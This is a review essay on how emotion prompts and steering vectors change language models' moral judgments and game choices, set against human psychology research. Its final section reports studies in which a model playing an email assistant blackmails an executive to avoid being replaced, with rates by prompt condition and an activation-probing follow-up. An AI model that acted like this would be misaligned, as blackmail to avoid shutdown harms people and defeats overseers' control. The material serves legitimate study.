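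In one set, the speaker gives four different reasons for feeling justified in expecting a boyfriend to take them to dinner. The ratings below are invented, but their averages match those in Saim and Jiang's worked example.

| Reason for expecting dinner | Label | Rating without emotion | Rating with negative emotion |
|---|---|---|---|
| It is the couple's anniversary | reasonable | 6 | 4 |
| It is the speaker's birthday | reasonable | 5 | 4 |
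| The boyfriend's brother died | unreasonable | 4 | 5 |
| The speaker cheated on him | unreasonable | 2 | 4 |

The measure is the gap between the two labels:

$$G = \text{mean(reasonable)} - \text{mean(unreasonable)}.$$

Without emotion, G is 5.5 − 3.0 = 2.5. With the negative emotion, it is 4.0 − 4.5 = −0.5. Saim and Jiang call it a collapse when the gap's absolute value shrinks and a flip when its sign changes, so this set shows both. If G had fallen from 2.5 to 1, it would have collapsed without flipping, and the model would still have preferred the reasonable claims.

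Both require the emotion to affect reasonable and unreasonable claims differently. Negative emotions mostly lowered ratings of reasonable claims more than ratings of unreasonable ones. Anger, for example, lowered Qwen-3-30B's ratings of reasonable claims by 2.02 points. Positive emotions tended to raise ratings of unreasonable claims more, and compassion raised Qwen-3-8B's ratings of those by 1.47 points. The scale may explain some of this. A claim rated 6 can rise by only one point but fall by five, so even an emotion that has the same underlying effect on all claims can narrow the gap between reasonable and unreasonable ones.

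Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from 2024, had the highest flip rate under negative emotion, at 20% of sets, and flipped 11% under positive emotion. Qwen-3-8B flipped 19% and 18%, GPT-OSS-20B flipped 16% and 14%, and Llama-3.3-70B flipped 7% in both conditions. Qwen-3-30B, Gemini-3-Flash and GPT-5.1 flipped only 3% or 4%. The 20% is the share of four-claim sets in which the order of two averages changed. Saim and Jiang describe it as a share of binary moral judgments, but the models never gave binary judgments.

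Collapse rates, at 18% to 58%, are weaker evidence than flip rates because even a decline in the gap from 2.5 to 2.25 counts as a collapse. If emotion only made ratings noisier, gaps would still shrink roughly as often as they grew, so a rate near 50% is compatible with no systematic effect. Chance is less likely to produce flips, but it can, especially when the original gap is small. The published formula also counts a gap that falls to exactly zero as a flip. There is no baseline for how often each model flips a set when it rates the same claims twice without any emotion.

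### Remorse and what it tells the reader

Two models, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen-3-30B, rated acts slightly higher on average under negative emotion. The main reason is remorse, which is unpleasant but tended to raise ratings. When Saim and Jiang left out the items with remorse, Qwen-3-30B's average shift changed from +0.15 to −0.38 and GPT-OSS-20B's from +0.12 to −0.04. Relief is pleasant but often lowered ratings, and the positive shift increased in all seven models when it was left out.

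Saim and Jiang argue that these recalculations show the general pattern is robust. However, they removed the two emotions because those emotions went against the pattern, and removing exceptions always makes a pattern look stronger. The exceptions are more useful as clues to why the ratings change.

Saim and Jiang's explanation for remorse is that it shows the narrator recognises the wrong, which often leads people to forgive. Relief suggests that the narrator expected trouble and so may have known the act was questionable. Pride or joy about a doubtful act can seem callous. These explanations all treat the emotion as information about the narrator, and people routinely make such inferences. Hareli and Hess, in *Apologies, forgiveness and the social perception of emotions*, describe how observers infer from an expressed emotion how the person sees the situation and what they are inclined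 to do.

This again raises the main objection to treating the results as emotional influence. The model may use the emotion words only as evidence about the narrator, without entering any state that resembles remorse.

The two explanations make somewhat different predictions. Anger usually lowers ratings and remorse usually raises them, but both should lower ratings if unpleasant words put the model into a generally negative state that made it harsher. The reversal is even clearer in GPT-OSS-20B's ratings of unreasonable claims from ETHICS, which compassion lowered by 1.48 points and remorse raised by 1.70. General unpleasantness can't explain this, but it makes sense if the model considers what each emotion implies about someone who claims something they don't deserve.

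Still, the information account may be too flexible, because it could also have explained the opposite result. If remorse had lowered the ratings, one could have said that the narrator's remorse confirmed that the act was wrong. The account also doesn't rule out a role for internal emotion patterns. A model has to represent remorse in some way to reason about it, and that representation may well contribute to the rating. The exceptions do count against a simple mood effect, in which pleasant words make the model lenient and unpleasant words make it harsh.

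The design of the experiment favours the information account too. Saim and Jiang told GPT-5.1 not to add reasons such as "because" or "due to", so that the emotion would be purely affective. But one of their four sentence templates begins with "Out of" followed by the emotion, which states a motive. Cutting off a daughter's internet access out of compassion is a different act from doing so out of anger, and most ethical theories allow motive to matter.

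The choice of emotions is another problem, because GPT-5.1 was instructed to provide ones that were plausible for the narrator and created a strong moral contrast. Compassion will therefore appear mostly where it is a believable response, and its large positive effect may partly reflect those situations. Saim and Jiang write that they used the emotions uniformly, but using each emotion equally often doesn't make the assignment random. A better design would assign emotions to situations at random, though this would produce some odd sentences.

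The rating prompt is probably the most serious weakness. It shows the model all three versions of a situation and instructs it to consider how much acceptability changes when the emotions are added. The model must also write a sentence comparing each emotional version with the original. A human participant given these instructions would guess that the experimenter expected a difference. The ratings may therefore reflect the model's opinion about how much emotion ought to matter, which could differ from how it would rate a version shown alone.

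Showing the versions together also makes it hard to study any emotional state. When the model rates the sad version, the joyful one is already in its context. If emotional words do produce a lasting internal state, the model would be in a mixture of the joyful and sad states. Rating each version in a separate call would avoid both problems.

An experimenter could also separate emotion from information by giving the emotion to someone unconnected with the act. For example, a user might mention a bereavement and then ask about a stranger's purebred puppy. The user's grief isn't evidence about the stranger, so a harsher rating would be hard to justify as an inference. Coda-Forno and colleagues came close to this design with their anxious passages, and neutral passages had about the same effect. Emotional pressure aimed at the model itself doesn't always matter either. The model that Tagliabue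 and colleagues tested never picked the harmful button in 560 choices after abusive conversations.

### The human raters

Saim and Jiang also asked four people to rate 100 of the Social-Chem-101 situations in all three versions. The average rating was 3.82 for the originals, 4.02 with positive emotions and 4.07 with negative ones. The raters were thus slightly more lenient with either kind of emotion. Saim and Jiang conclude that the models' systematic shifts reveal an alignment gap.

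The change in each annotator's average rating, compared with the originals, makes this conclusion much less certain:

| Annotator | Change with positive emotion | Change with negative emotion |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.31 | −0.26 |
| 2 | +0.47 | +0.31 |
| 3 | −0.05 | +0.08 |
| 4 | +0.08 | +0.85 |

Most of the average increase under negative emotion comes from annotator 4, whose ratings rose by 0.85. The other three annotators' ratings rose by an average of 0.04. Annotator 1 followed the models' typical pattern, giving higher ratings under positive emotions and lower ratings under negative ones.

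Treating the four annotators as a random sample of people gives a 95% confidence interval of about −0.5 to +1.0 for the shift with negative emotions, which includes the average shifts of five of the seven models. The evidence that models differ from people is somewhat stronger for positive emotions, where the interval runs from about −0.2 to +0.6 and four models lie above it. Qwen-3-8B probably reacts more strongly than most people would, but four annotators are too few to tell whether GPT-5.1 differs from people.

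Remorse raised acceptability ratings for all four human annotators, as it usually did for the models, which also makes the models' response to remorse look less like a defect. Anger had no consistent effect on the annotators' ratings, with changes ranging from a decrease of 1.1 points to an increase of 0.6, but it generally lowered the models' ratings. These figures are rough because 100 situations split among six negative emotions leave only about 17 for each. If the difference in the effect of anger holds up in a larger sample, the models may be more likely than people to treat anger as a sign of guilt.

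### Incidental emotion in people

Saim and Jiang relate their findings to affect-as-information theory, which holds that people use their feelings as evidence when making judgments. Someone nauseated by a bad smell might mistake the nausea for a reaction to the act they are reading about and condemn the act more harshly. Psychologists call such a feeling incidental because it is unrelated to the act.

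In Saim and Jiang's scenarios, the emotion belongs to the person who acts and may well be relevant, so their experiment is a poor test of the theory. Steering is closer to incidental emotion, because the experimenter adds an emotion that has no source in the text.

Psychologists have long disagreed about whether moral judgments come mainly from intuition or from reasoning. Jonathan Haidt's social intuitionist model, published in 2001, holds that quick intuitions, including emotions, directly cause moral judgments, and that reasoning mostly justifies them afterwards. Rationalist theories hold that the judgments come mainly from reasoning about things like harm. If Haidt is right, an incidental emotion, meaning one unrelated to the case being judged, should be able to change a judgment.

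Most experiments on this use disgust. Landy and Goodwin (2015), in *Does Incidental Disgust Amplify Moral Judgment?*, explain that rotting food or insects can cause disgust without anyone having done wrong. Anger usually involves the thought that somebody has done wrong. In an early experiment they review, researchers hypnotised participants to feel a pang of disgust at the word "take" or "often". The participants judged acts more harshly when the description contained their word. Other researchers induced disgust with a foul-smelling spray, a filthy desk or a disgusting toilet scene from the film *Trainspotting*.

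Landy and Goodwin combined 50 such experiments, 19 of them unpublished. They measured the effect as Cohen's d, the difference between the disgusted group and the control group divided by the standard deviation. The combined estimate was small, d = 0.11, with a confidence interval from 0.04 to 0.19. They calculated that disgust would explain about 0.3% of the variation in people's judgments.

Even this estimate may be too high. Published studies averaged 0.17 and unpublished ones 0.03, which suggests that researchers and journals were more likely to publish positive results. Small studies are less precise, so their results should scatter widely but evenly around the true effect. Among the published studies, too many of the small ones lay on the positive side. Landy and Goodwin used trim and fill, which adds hypothetical missing studies until the scatter is symmetrical. It added ten, and the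 estimate for the published literature fell to −0.01, with an interval from −0.12 to 0.10. The method assumes that the imbalance comes from missing studies, so it could overcorrect if there is another cause, such as small studies using stronger sources of disgust.

These experiments also have a confound similar to the problem with emotion words. Participants seated at a filthy desk may disapprove of the experimenter, and those who watch the toilet scene may disapprove of the character. Their later judgments could then be harsher because they are already thinking about bad conduct. Landy and Goodwin therefore treat 0.11 as an upper bound.

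In the meta-analysis, disgusting tastes and smells also had the largest effects, while imagining, remembering or reading about something disgusting had practically none. Text is ordinarily the only way to induce an emotion in a text-only model, so the closest human evidence gives little reason to expect an incidental effect. Models could still differ from people, since they have no other, potentially stronger channel.

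The larger effect of taste has not replicated well either. It rested partly on an experiment with 57 people, in which those who drank something bitter judged acts more harshly. *Reexamining the Effect of Gustatory Disgust on Moral Judgment* repeated the experiment in eleven studies with 1,137 participants. The combined effect was smaller than in the original, and its confidence interval included zero. Participants who drank the bitter liquid judged acts more harshly than those given a neutral drink in one analysis, but not more harshly than those given a sweet one.

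When an effect does appear, disgust may not be the cause. In *Effects of Experienced Disgust on Morally-Relevant Judgments*, Olatunji, Puncochar and Cox (2016) had participants judge offences while holding one hand in imitation vomit, ice water or room-temperature water. The ice water produced the harshest judgments. If the experiment had compared only vomit with room-temperature water, an effect of general discomfort could have looked like an effect of disgust.

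Joshua Greene's dual-process theory associates quick emotional responses with rules, such as not killing, and deliberation with judgments based on consequences, such as sacrificing one person to save five. Researchers usually test it by making deliberation harder, for example with a time limit or a distracting task. *The effect of cognitive load, ego depletion, induction and time restriction* (Rehren, 2024) combined 68 results from 14,003 participants. The overall effect was in the direction Greene predicts but was not statistically significant. This gives the theory little support, though most of these manipulations target deliberation rather than emotion.

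These dilemmas also make it hard to tell what has changed in a person's judgment. Gawronski and Ng (2024), in *Beyond Trolleyology*, point out that someone who becomes more willing to push a man off a bridge to save five others may care more about the five, care less about the rule against killing, or be more inclined to act in general. They recommend presenting each dilemma in four versions, which vary whether acting does more good than harm and whether a moral norm forbids or requires the action. People who care about consequences will respond to the first change, people who care about norms will respond to the second, and people who just prefer to do nothing will refuse to act in all four versions.

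## Emotions in economic games, risky choices and moral dilemmas

Unlike ratings, economic games can make people pay for a moral choice, so researchers can use them to test whether an emotion still matters when acting on it is expensive. In third-party punishment, an observer who has lost nothing can pay to punish someone for treating another person unfairly. People often do, and psychologists usually attribute this partly to anger.

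### Paying to punish an unfair split

Liu, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Outraged AI*, had 1,017 people and four language models play 60 rounds of such a game. In each round, two other players have jointly earned 30 points, and Player 1 divides them either equally or in their own favor, from 16:14 up to 20:10. The observer has 10 points and can keep them all or give up a set number, from 0 to 9, to cut Player 1's earnings to zero. The six splits and ten amounts make 60 rounds, each with new players. Player 2 gains nothing from the punishment, so an observer who cares only about points has no reason to punish. Each point was worth 0.01 yuan to the human participants, but the models' points were only numbers in the prompt.

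Before and after each decision, the observer reported an emotion as two numbers from −100 to 100, one for pleasantness and one for intensity. Each model did this in character, playing 1,017 roles, one for each human participant. The prompt listed that person's age, gender and scores on psychological tests, including sensitivity to injustice and emotional reactivity. Describing a character as emotionally reactive could lead the model to report strong emotions, whatever its activations contain.

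After unfair splits, the models reported feelings 19 to 48 points more negative than people did, and they punished more often. People punished more as the split became more unfair and less as the price of punishing rose. The models behaved more as if they followed a rule. Their punishment rate jumped between splits of 15:15 and 16:14 and then stayed high, and price made less difference.

Liu and colleagues measured the role of emotion in three ways. They correlated reported pleasantness with the decision to punish. They trained a classifier to predict each decision from the unfairness, the price and the two emotion ratings, and calculated how much each input contributed to its predictions. They also reran the game without asking about emotions. The last column below shows the factor by which asking multiplied the odds of punishing, converted from their regression coefficients.

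| Player | Correlation of pleasantness with punishing | Weight of emotion | Weight of price | Effect of asking about emotion on the odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | −0.19 | 0.19 | −0.29 | × 2 |
| o3-mini | −0.73 | 0.57 | −0.23 | × 2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −0.62 | 0.56 | −0.18 | × 5 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | −0.44 | 0.44 | −0.09 | × 11 |
| GPT-3.5 | −0.10 | 0.08 | +0.14 | × 169 |

In three of the four models, emotion influenced punishment more than it did in people, and price influenced it less. GPT-3.5, unusually, punished more when punishment cost more. The part of unfairness's effect on punishment that was mediated by reported emotion shrank in people as punishment became more expensive, but tripled in o3-mini between low and high prices.

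These results don't establish that emotion caused the punishment. The correlations control for price but not for how unfair the split was. If a model reports worse feelings about a 20:10 split than about a 16:14 split and punishes it more, the two will correlate even if the reported feeling has no influence. The classifier has the same problem, because it can use unfairness and reported emotion almost interchangeably when they rise together.

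The causal claim therefore depends on comparing runs with and without emotion questions. Liu and colleagues call the result the first causal evidence that language models use emotion in moral decisions, and they suggest that the decisions may come from an intermediate emotional state. But they changed only the prompt and left examining activations to future work. Asking about emotions implies that feelings are relevant, and a model that has just written "−70" about a split will probably continue in a way that fits that number.

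The study did include a control for reporting numbers, in which participants solved simple sums on the same grid. People punished slightly more after reporting emotions than after solving sums (d = 0.19), but the study reports this comparison only for people. In the models, any extra step before the decision might have increased punishment. Similarly, in the experiment by Coda-Forno and colleagues, neutral passages made GPT models' answers about as biased as anxious passages did.

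The table also shows that asking about emotion had a larger effect in models whose reported emotions were less closely tied to their decisions. GPT-3.5 had the weakest tie and by far the largest effect, and o3-mini had the strongest tie and the smallest effect. If asking worked by making the model's emotion more influential, one would expect the opposite order. Four models are too few to settle this, and odds become extreme when a model almost always or almost never punishes. Still, the pattern looks more like a general reaction to the changed prompt than like an emotion gaining influence.

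An overlapping team used nearly the same 60-round game in a larger simulation of helping, donating and other prosocial behavior (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025, *Simulating Prosocial Behavior and Social Contagion in LLM Agents under Institutional Interventions*). They tested five models, including GPT-4o and two small open ones, and compared them with 54 people. They stress that the models' punishments did respond to both unfairness and price, which is compatible with the finding that models respond to price less than people do. They recorded emotional responses but did not manipulate them, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether those responses affected the models' choices.

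### Steering small models in seven games

Activation steering avoids the problem of suggestive questions because the prompt stays the same. In *On Emotion-Sensitive Decision Making of Small Language Model Agents*, Lin, Du and colleagues (2026) steered 23 models, with 270 million to 4 billion parameters, in seven games. In the Ultimatum Game, one player proposes a split, and if the other rejects it, both get nothing. In the Trust Game, one player hands over money and the other decides how much to return. The others were the Prisoner's Dilemma, the Stag Hunt (a test of whether players will risk cooperating), a bidding war in which players can escalate to avoid losing what they have already spent, a sealed-bid auction and a guessing game. Lin and colleagues turned the games into short scenes from the strategy games *Diplomacy* and *StarCraft II* or from ordinary workplaces, and removed emotional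 wording from the answer options.

Lin and colleagues derived the emotion vectors from 241 short descriptions of events that had caused anger, joy, fear, disgust, sadness or surprise. They contrasted each emotion with the other five, which is sensible because it removes much of what all emotional texts have in common. They then took the first principal component of the contrasts at each layer. The published procedure subtracts the average contrast before this step, which is as hard to justify here as in the method of Yong and colleagues. A principal component also has no natural sign, so unless somebody fixes it afterwards, the vector for fear could as easily push away from fear as toward it.

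They added the vector at every token and at every layer in the middle third of the model, with coefficients of 0.6, 0.8, 1.0 and 1.5, which were not scaled to the size of the activations. To check that the vectors induced the right emotion, they steered Qwen2.5 models one layer at a time and had the models pick their current emotion from a list. With a coefficient of 1, the anger vector made "anger" the top answer in 20 of 88 layers, the happiness vector succeeded in 3, and the vectors for sadness, fear, disgust and surprise succeeded in none. Much larger coefficients worked somewhat better, but the fear vector never succeeded in more than 7 layers. Steering a third of the layers together is stronger than steering one, so the vectors may have had more effect in the games than in this check, but it remains doubtful that the fear vector induced much fear.

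Lin and colleagues used two measures. For the response y under emotion e and the unsteered response y⁰, on an item whose possible responses span a range R, they are

$$\text{drift} = \text{mean}\left(\frac{|y^{e} - y^{0}|}{R}\right), \qquad \text{aligned drift} = \text{mean}\left(\frac{d\,(y^{e} - y^{0})}{R}\right),$$

where d is +1 or −1 depending on which way human research says the emotion should push, and 0 where it gives no clear direction. Suppose that steering flips 30 of 100 yes-or-no choices, 20 of them in the human direction and 10 in the other. Drift is then 0.30 and aligned drift is 0.10.

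When the 23 models answered without written reasoning, the emotion vectors produced an average drift of 0.22 and random vectors produced 0.23. The random vectors moved choices slightly more in 20 of the 23 models. When the models reasoned first, random vectors moved choices more in all 23, by 0.005 to 0.008. Most of the movement that Lin and colleagues attribute to emotion is therefore what any disturbance of this kind would cause.

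Aligned drift averaged about 0.03 for emotion vectors and practically zero for random ones, so a small part of the effect does seem to depend on the emotion. This average is somewhat understated because nearly half of the combinations of game and emotion have no human prediction and count as zero. Much of the alignment comes from one role, the player who can reject an offer in the Ultimatum Game, where aligned drift reached 0.33 in the larger Zamba2 model. But the human literature predicts more rejections under anger, disgust, fear and sadness, so a vector that simply made a model answer "reject" more often would match the human prediction for four of the six emotions.

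In some games, the models' choices shifted in the opposite direction from the one expected of people. Anger should make people persist in a bidding war and fear should make them quit, yet several models had a negative aligned drift in that game. Lin and colleagues treat these reversals as evidence that emotion directions don't map onto human motives, but the reversals they cite are at most 0.015 in magnitude and could be noise. Google's Gemma 3 models failed more clearly. Their choices drifted about as much as other models' did, but with no lean in the human direction. The drift also hardly changed when the coefficient rose from 0.6 to 1.5, though an emotional effect should have grown with it. These models may have had such unstable preferences that any small perturbation changed their answers.

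In 18 of the 23 models, emotion vectors moved choices more when the model reasoned before answering. Lin and colleagues suggest that reasoning gives an emotional bias more opportunities to build up. However, in 19 models the random vectors also had a larger effect with reasoning, so long reasoning seems to amplify disturbances of every kind.

### Fear, gambles and consistent preferences

It is hard to say that an emotion changed a model's preferences if the model had no stable preferences before. In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) therefore started with four conditions that economists require of a rational chooser. Completeness means having a definite preference, which they tested by asking each question twice, with the order of the options reversed the second time. Transitivity means that someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. Continuity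 means that someone choosing between a sure sum and a gamble switches to the gamble only once as the chance of winning rises. Independence means that mixing the same third outcome into both options doesn't reverse the preference between them.

Models satisfied these conditions much more often when they wrote out their reasoning first. Without it, they were often about as willing to take a bad gamble as a good one. Emotion from either a prompt or a vector lowered the scores modestly, and more so at higher strengths. Tak and colleagues therefore focused on Qwen3-4B with reasoning switched on.

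They built the vectors from probes trained on emotional and neutral Reddit comments, scaled them to a length of one, and multiplied them by a coefficient before adding them at layers 25 and 26. The coefficient's working range was 20 to 40 for Qwen3-4B, 80 to 100 for Qwen3-8B, and 8 to 10 for Olmo 3 7B. In the prompt condition, they told the model to act like someone feeling the emotion and used adverbs to set the intensity.

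The main test of risk offered a choice between a sure sum and a gamble whose average payoff was 5% to 15% higher or lower. For example, the choice could be between a sure \$20 and a 40% chance of \$55, which is worth \$22 on average. Without steering, Qwen3-4B took the good gambles and refused the bad ones almost mechanically. Prompting it to be afraid stopped it from gambling at all, even when the prompt described the fear as mild. Steering it with the fear vector made it more cautious but left it sensitive to the odds, which is closer to how frightened people behave.

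One can put a size on the vector's effect by assuming that the model values a payoff of x dollars at

$$u(x) = x^{\rho}.$$

A ρ of 1 means the model is neutral about risk, and lower values mean it is more cautious. As Tak and colleagues increased the strength of the fear vector, ρ fell from about 0.95 to about 0.8. At 0.95, a coin flip for \$100 or nothing is worth a sure \$48 to the model, and at 0.8 it is worth \$42. Loss aversion also rose gradually. Without steering, the model accepted a coin flip when the possible gain was about as large as the possible loss, but at the highest strengths the gain had to be about 1.5 times the loss. Prompted fear made the model refuse every such bet.

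This is probably the best evidence in these studies that an emotion vector can influence choices in a graded and sensible way. But Tak and colleagues compare steered models only with the unsteered model, so we can't tell whether a random vector of the same length would have had a similar effect. In Lin and colleagues' games, comparing against random vectors removed most of the apparent effect. A larger vector could also make a model refuse gambles just by making it worse at arithmetic, and at high coefficients Qwen3-4B did become less responsive to the odds.

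A published reasoning trace from Qwen3-8B illustrates how incoherent reasoning could be mistaken for an effect of emotion. The model had to choose between \$100 today and \$105 tomorrow, with a fear vector applied at a coefficient of 100, the top of the recommended range. It wrote that it was shaking, misread the question as asking which option was worse, lost track of the question, and reasoned in circles for several paragraphs before choosing the \$100. In the data, this counts as fear producing a preference for immediate money, but it looks more like a breakdown in the model's reasoning.

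Prices for ordinary objects offer another check on whether the effects belong to particular emotions. In people, sadness lowers the price they ask when selling something and raises the price they will pay for it. Disgust lowers both. Qwen3-4B named these average prices for things like mugs and umbrellas:

| Condition | Selling price | Buying price |
|---|---|---|
| No emotion | \$5.17 | \$7.89 |
| Sadness vector | \$5.21 | \$9.95 |
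| Disgust vector | \$4.12 | \$10.14 |
| Sadness prompt | \$4.45 | \$7.44 |
| Disgust prompt | \$3.18 | \$4.82 |

The disgust prompt lowered both prices, as disgust does in people. The disgust vector instead raised the buying price by more than \$2, and the sadness vector apparently had nearly the same effect. No theory of disgust predicts that it makes people pay more for a mug. Tak and colleagues treat these shifts as secondary because the model's normal prices are already strange (people usually ask more for their own mug than they would pay for a new one). Still, the similar effects are what one would expect if both vectors mostly carried general unpleasantness or just disturbed the model.

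### Steering fairness, blame and condemnation

Tak and colleagues also adapted human experiments with more moral content. In the Ultimatum Game, sadness and disgust made Qwen3-4B reject more unfair offers. Sadness also made it give more when it could share any part of a sum with a stranger who had no say. Anger made it recommend harsher punishment for people whose negligence or dishonesty had harmed someone. These effects all match findings in people. Tak and colleagues point out that the Ultimatum Game is so widely studied that models may have learned from their training data how emotions affect players.

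Anger produced the clearest departure from human behavior. Angry people allocate less public assistance to the needy than people in a neutral state, and sad people allocate more. Tak and colleagues showed the model short cases, such as a pneumonia patient who needs \$225 for home oxygen, and asked whether assistance should go up or down. Both the sadness and anger vectors increased the recommended assistance, and the anger vector did so in several model families. Tak and colleagues suspect that the anger vector mixes personal anger with moral outrage on behalf of the needy. This is plausible because a vector built from angry Reddit comments will include both. The result also fits the simpler explanation that any unpleasant vector increases the recommended assistance.

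Their most direct test of moral judgment concerned disgust. They collected short descriptions of cruelty, cheating and impure acts, some of them from the hypnosis experiment on disgust that Landy and Goodwin reviewed. One describes a man who cooks and eats his dog after a car has killed it. The model rated from 1 to 5 how much it agreed that the act is wrong, deserves punishment, does harm and has bad consequences, and that it would do the same. They asked each question with the answer options in both orders, and measured condemnation by averaging the ratings for wrongness and punishment.

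Disgust made the model condemn acts more strongly, whether a prompt or a vector induced it. The model still most strongly condemned the acts it considered most harmful, so the vector seems to have made it harsher overall without changing its view of which acts are worse. This is a better result than the reversals that Saim and Jiang found with emotion words. The effect is also stronger than the human literature would suggest, since incidental disgust has little or no effect on people's moral judgments.

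Agreement means a harsher verdict on both condemnation statements and both harm statements. A vector that made the model agree slightly more with everything would therefore produce the same pattern, including the intact link between harm and condemnation. The statement "I would engage in this behavior" could help to tell these explanations apart, because agreement with it should fall if the vector induces disgust but rise if the vector increases agreement in general. Reverse-worded statements, such as "this act is acceptable", would be an even simpler check, and random vectors would also help.

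*Sparks of Rationality* also gives an example of a prompted emotion corrupting a moral choice without any sign of emotional processing. Qwen3-4B had to say which of two actions is morally better. The first saves one life for certain. The second saves five lives with a probability of 25% and three otherwise, so even its worst outcome is better than the first action. Prompted to act afraid, the model calculated that the second action saves 3.5 lives on average, noted that it was probably the right answer, and then chose the first because a frightened person might avoid uncertainty. Tak and colleagues distinguish such "thinking about emotion" from the "emotional thinking" they see when they use vectors. In this trace, the fear functions as an instruction about which answer to give.

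*On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) built vectors from the differences in activations between plain moral dilemmas and versions with added emotional, consequentialist or relational context. Adding these vectors while the model read the plain dilemma shifted its preference much as the added text had. Per unit of steering, the shift was 0.028 for emotional context, 0.025 for consequentialist and 0.020 for relational, and all three confidence intervals excluded zero.

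The emotional vector worked, but only about as well as the other two. As with Saim and Jiang's emotion words, the vector may carry information about the people in the dilemma rather than a state like fear or sadness. The similarity of the three numbers is a reason for caution about what such vectors represent, and so is the finding in the title of another test, *Steering Vectors for Competing Ethical Frameworks Are Interchangeable* (2026).

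### Why a moral questionnaire may not predict conduct

Most of the moral results above are ratings. A change in a model's ratings would be a reasonable sign of a change in its behavior if one internal state controlled both. Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, tested this assumption for risk-taking. They added the same vector at the same strength while a model filled in a questionnaire about itself and while it performed a task. They used separate sessions so that the model's questionnaire answers couldn't influence its behavior in the task.

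The two tasks are standard in psychology. In one, the player turns over cards that bring gains until a bad card brings a loss. In the other, the player pumps up a balloon that earns more with every pump but may burst. One questionnaire asks directly about risky activities and the other covers general personality. Kocielnik and colleagues used four open models with seven or eight billion parameters and built vectors in nine ways, which fall into four groups by source. They divided each effect by the spread of effects from random vectors, and counted it only if the result exceeded 3.5 in the intended direction.

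| Source of the vector | Median effect on the tasks | Median effect on the questionnaires |
|---|---|---|
| Descriptions of a risk-taking person | 0.7 | 6.6 |
| Personality profiles that never mention risk | 0.4 | 8.9 |
| The model's own choices in a task | 42.1 | 1.8 |
| Instructions to take or avoid risks in a task | 6.2 | 6.9 (personality), 33.4 (risky activities) |

Vectors from descriptions of people made the models describe themselves as risk-takers but did not make them take risks. These vectors passed the threshold in 31 of 40 combinations of method, model and measure for the questionnaires, and in none of 40 for the tasks. Vectors from the models' own choices made them take risks but not describe themselves as risk-takers. Increasing the dose up to eightfold didn't eliminate this difference between self-description and behavior.

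Only the instruction vectors changed both the task and questionnaire results, and part of their effect on the tasks was superficial. An instruction such as "flip as many cards as possible" contains the idea of a large number, and the tasks measure risk by how many cards or pumps the model chooses. When Kocielnik and colleagues removed directions for quantities and similar cues, the instruction vectors kept only 32% of their effect on the tasks. The vectors that changed task results and those that changed questionnaire results also pointed in largely unrelated directions. Removing one set's directions from the other set's vectors left 92% to 102% of the original effect.

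Kocielnik and colleagues could even make a model's questionnaire answers and its behavior in the tasks shift in opposite directions. They combined a vector that changed task behavior with one that changed questionnaire answers, and reversed the sign of the second. Depending on the model, 69% to 89% of these combinations made it report more risk-taking while taking less risk, or the reverse.

Answers to a moral questionnaire could also fail to predict behavior. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) steered 14 models with moral concepts, which shifted their answers to a questionnaire about moral values, and describes this as causal control of moral behavior. In the risk study, though, large changes in questionnaire answers did not predict behavior. Emotion vectors are usually more like the vectors that failed in that study, because researchers build them from stories or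 comments about emotional people and not from a model's own decisions. So if a disgust vector raises a model's condemnation on a five-point scale, the model may still be just as willing to cheat.

The comparison is an analogy and may not hold, because risk-taking isn't an emotion and rating a stranger's act differs from describing oneself. Fear vectors built from Reddit comments did change how Qwen3-4B gambled, although the reported effects don't include a comparison with random vectors. The pain vector of Tagliabue and colleagues also changed an action, and changed it more than random vectors did. Text-based vectors can evidently affect choices in some models and tasks. Self-descriptions and conduct may also be more closely connected in larger models than in models of this size.

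Even a vector that changes what a model does may work only on a narrow range of tasks. The vectors from the models' own choices had very large effects on the task they came from but only 7% of that effect on the other task, although both measure how willing a player is to take risks. So a fear vector that makes a model refuse coin flips gives little reason to expect a change in whether the model falsifies a hospital record. Testing this would require applying the same vector at the same strength to both the judgment and the act, and comparing both effects with those of random vectors.

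## Blackmail under a desperate or calm direction

Some steering experiments put the model in a simulated job where it can resort to blackmail. The usual scenario comes from a 2025 study by Lynch and colleagues on agentic misalignment, their term for an AI agent pursuing its own aims against its instructions. The model plays Alex, an assistant with access to a company's email. The messages show that a new executive is about to have Alex replaced and is having an affair. Alex can email anyone, so it can argue honestly for staying or threaten to reveal the affair.

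The post *Blackmail at 8 Billion Parameters* describes runs of the scenario on seven open models, 100 per condition, with GPT-4o judging whether each response was blackmail. Google's Gemma 3 12B had the highest rate, at 28%. Two models with at least 70 billion parameters blackmailed in only 3% and 4% of runs, and three smaller ones never did. Gemma's rate depended heavily on the prompt:

| Version of the scenario | Blackmail by Gemma 3 12B |
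|---|---|
| Replacement and a conflict of goals | 28% |
| Conflict of goals only | 0% |
| Replacement only | 1% |
| Neither | 0% |
| Both, with safety instructions | 15% |
| Both, with permissive instructions | 61% |

The conflict of goals is between Alex's American interests and the company's new global direction. Under the permissive instructions, all strategies are acceptable, including using personal information. Without the conflict of goals, the threat of replacement almost never led to blackmail. If the threat produces something like desperation in the activations, that state is apparently not enough by itself to cause blackmail.

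Developers have since trained this behavior out of some models. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached a blackmail rate near zero after training on similar scenarios, though it still misbehaved more often than later Claude models in situations unlike the training scenarios. In the paper's experiments on Claude Sonnet 4, training on examples of good conduct lowered the average rate of misaligned actions in three tests from 22% to 15%. Training on examples in which the assistant also reasoned about its ethics lowered it to about 3%.

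Kutasov and colleagues think that a model without such training treats the prompt as the start of a dramatic story and continues it the way stories about AI tend to go. A desperation vector might therefore work by making the story more dramatic. A steering experiment needs a model that sometimes blackmails and sometimes doesn't, so Gemma 3 12B is more useful here than a model that never blackmails.

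### Reading the decision

In a follow-up post, *Steering blackmail through a model's emotional state*, the same author examined Gemma's activations. Every run used the same prompt, but the responses varied because the model picks each word with some randomness. It blackmailed the executive in about two thirds of runs. This is close to the 61% in the table, so the experiment probably used the permissive instructions.

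The author collected 83 runs with blackmail and a matched set without it, then trained a probe at each of the model's 48 layers to tell the two sets apart. They repeated the training with shuffled labels to measure how well a probe would do by chance, and corrected for testing so many layers.

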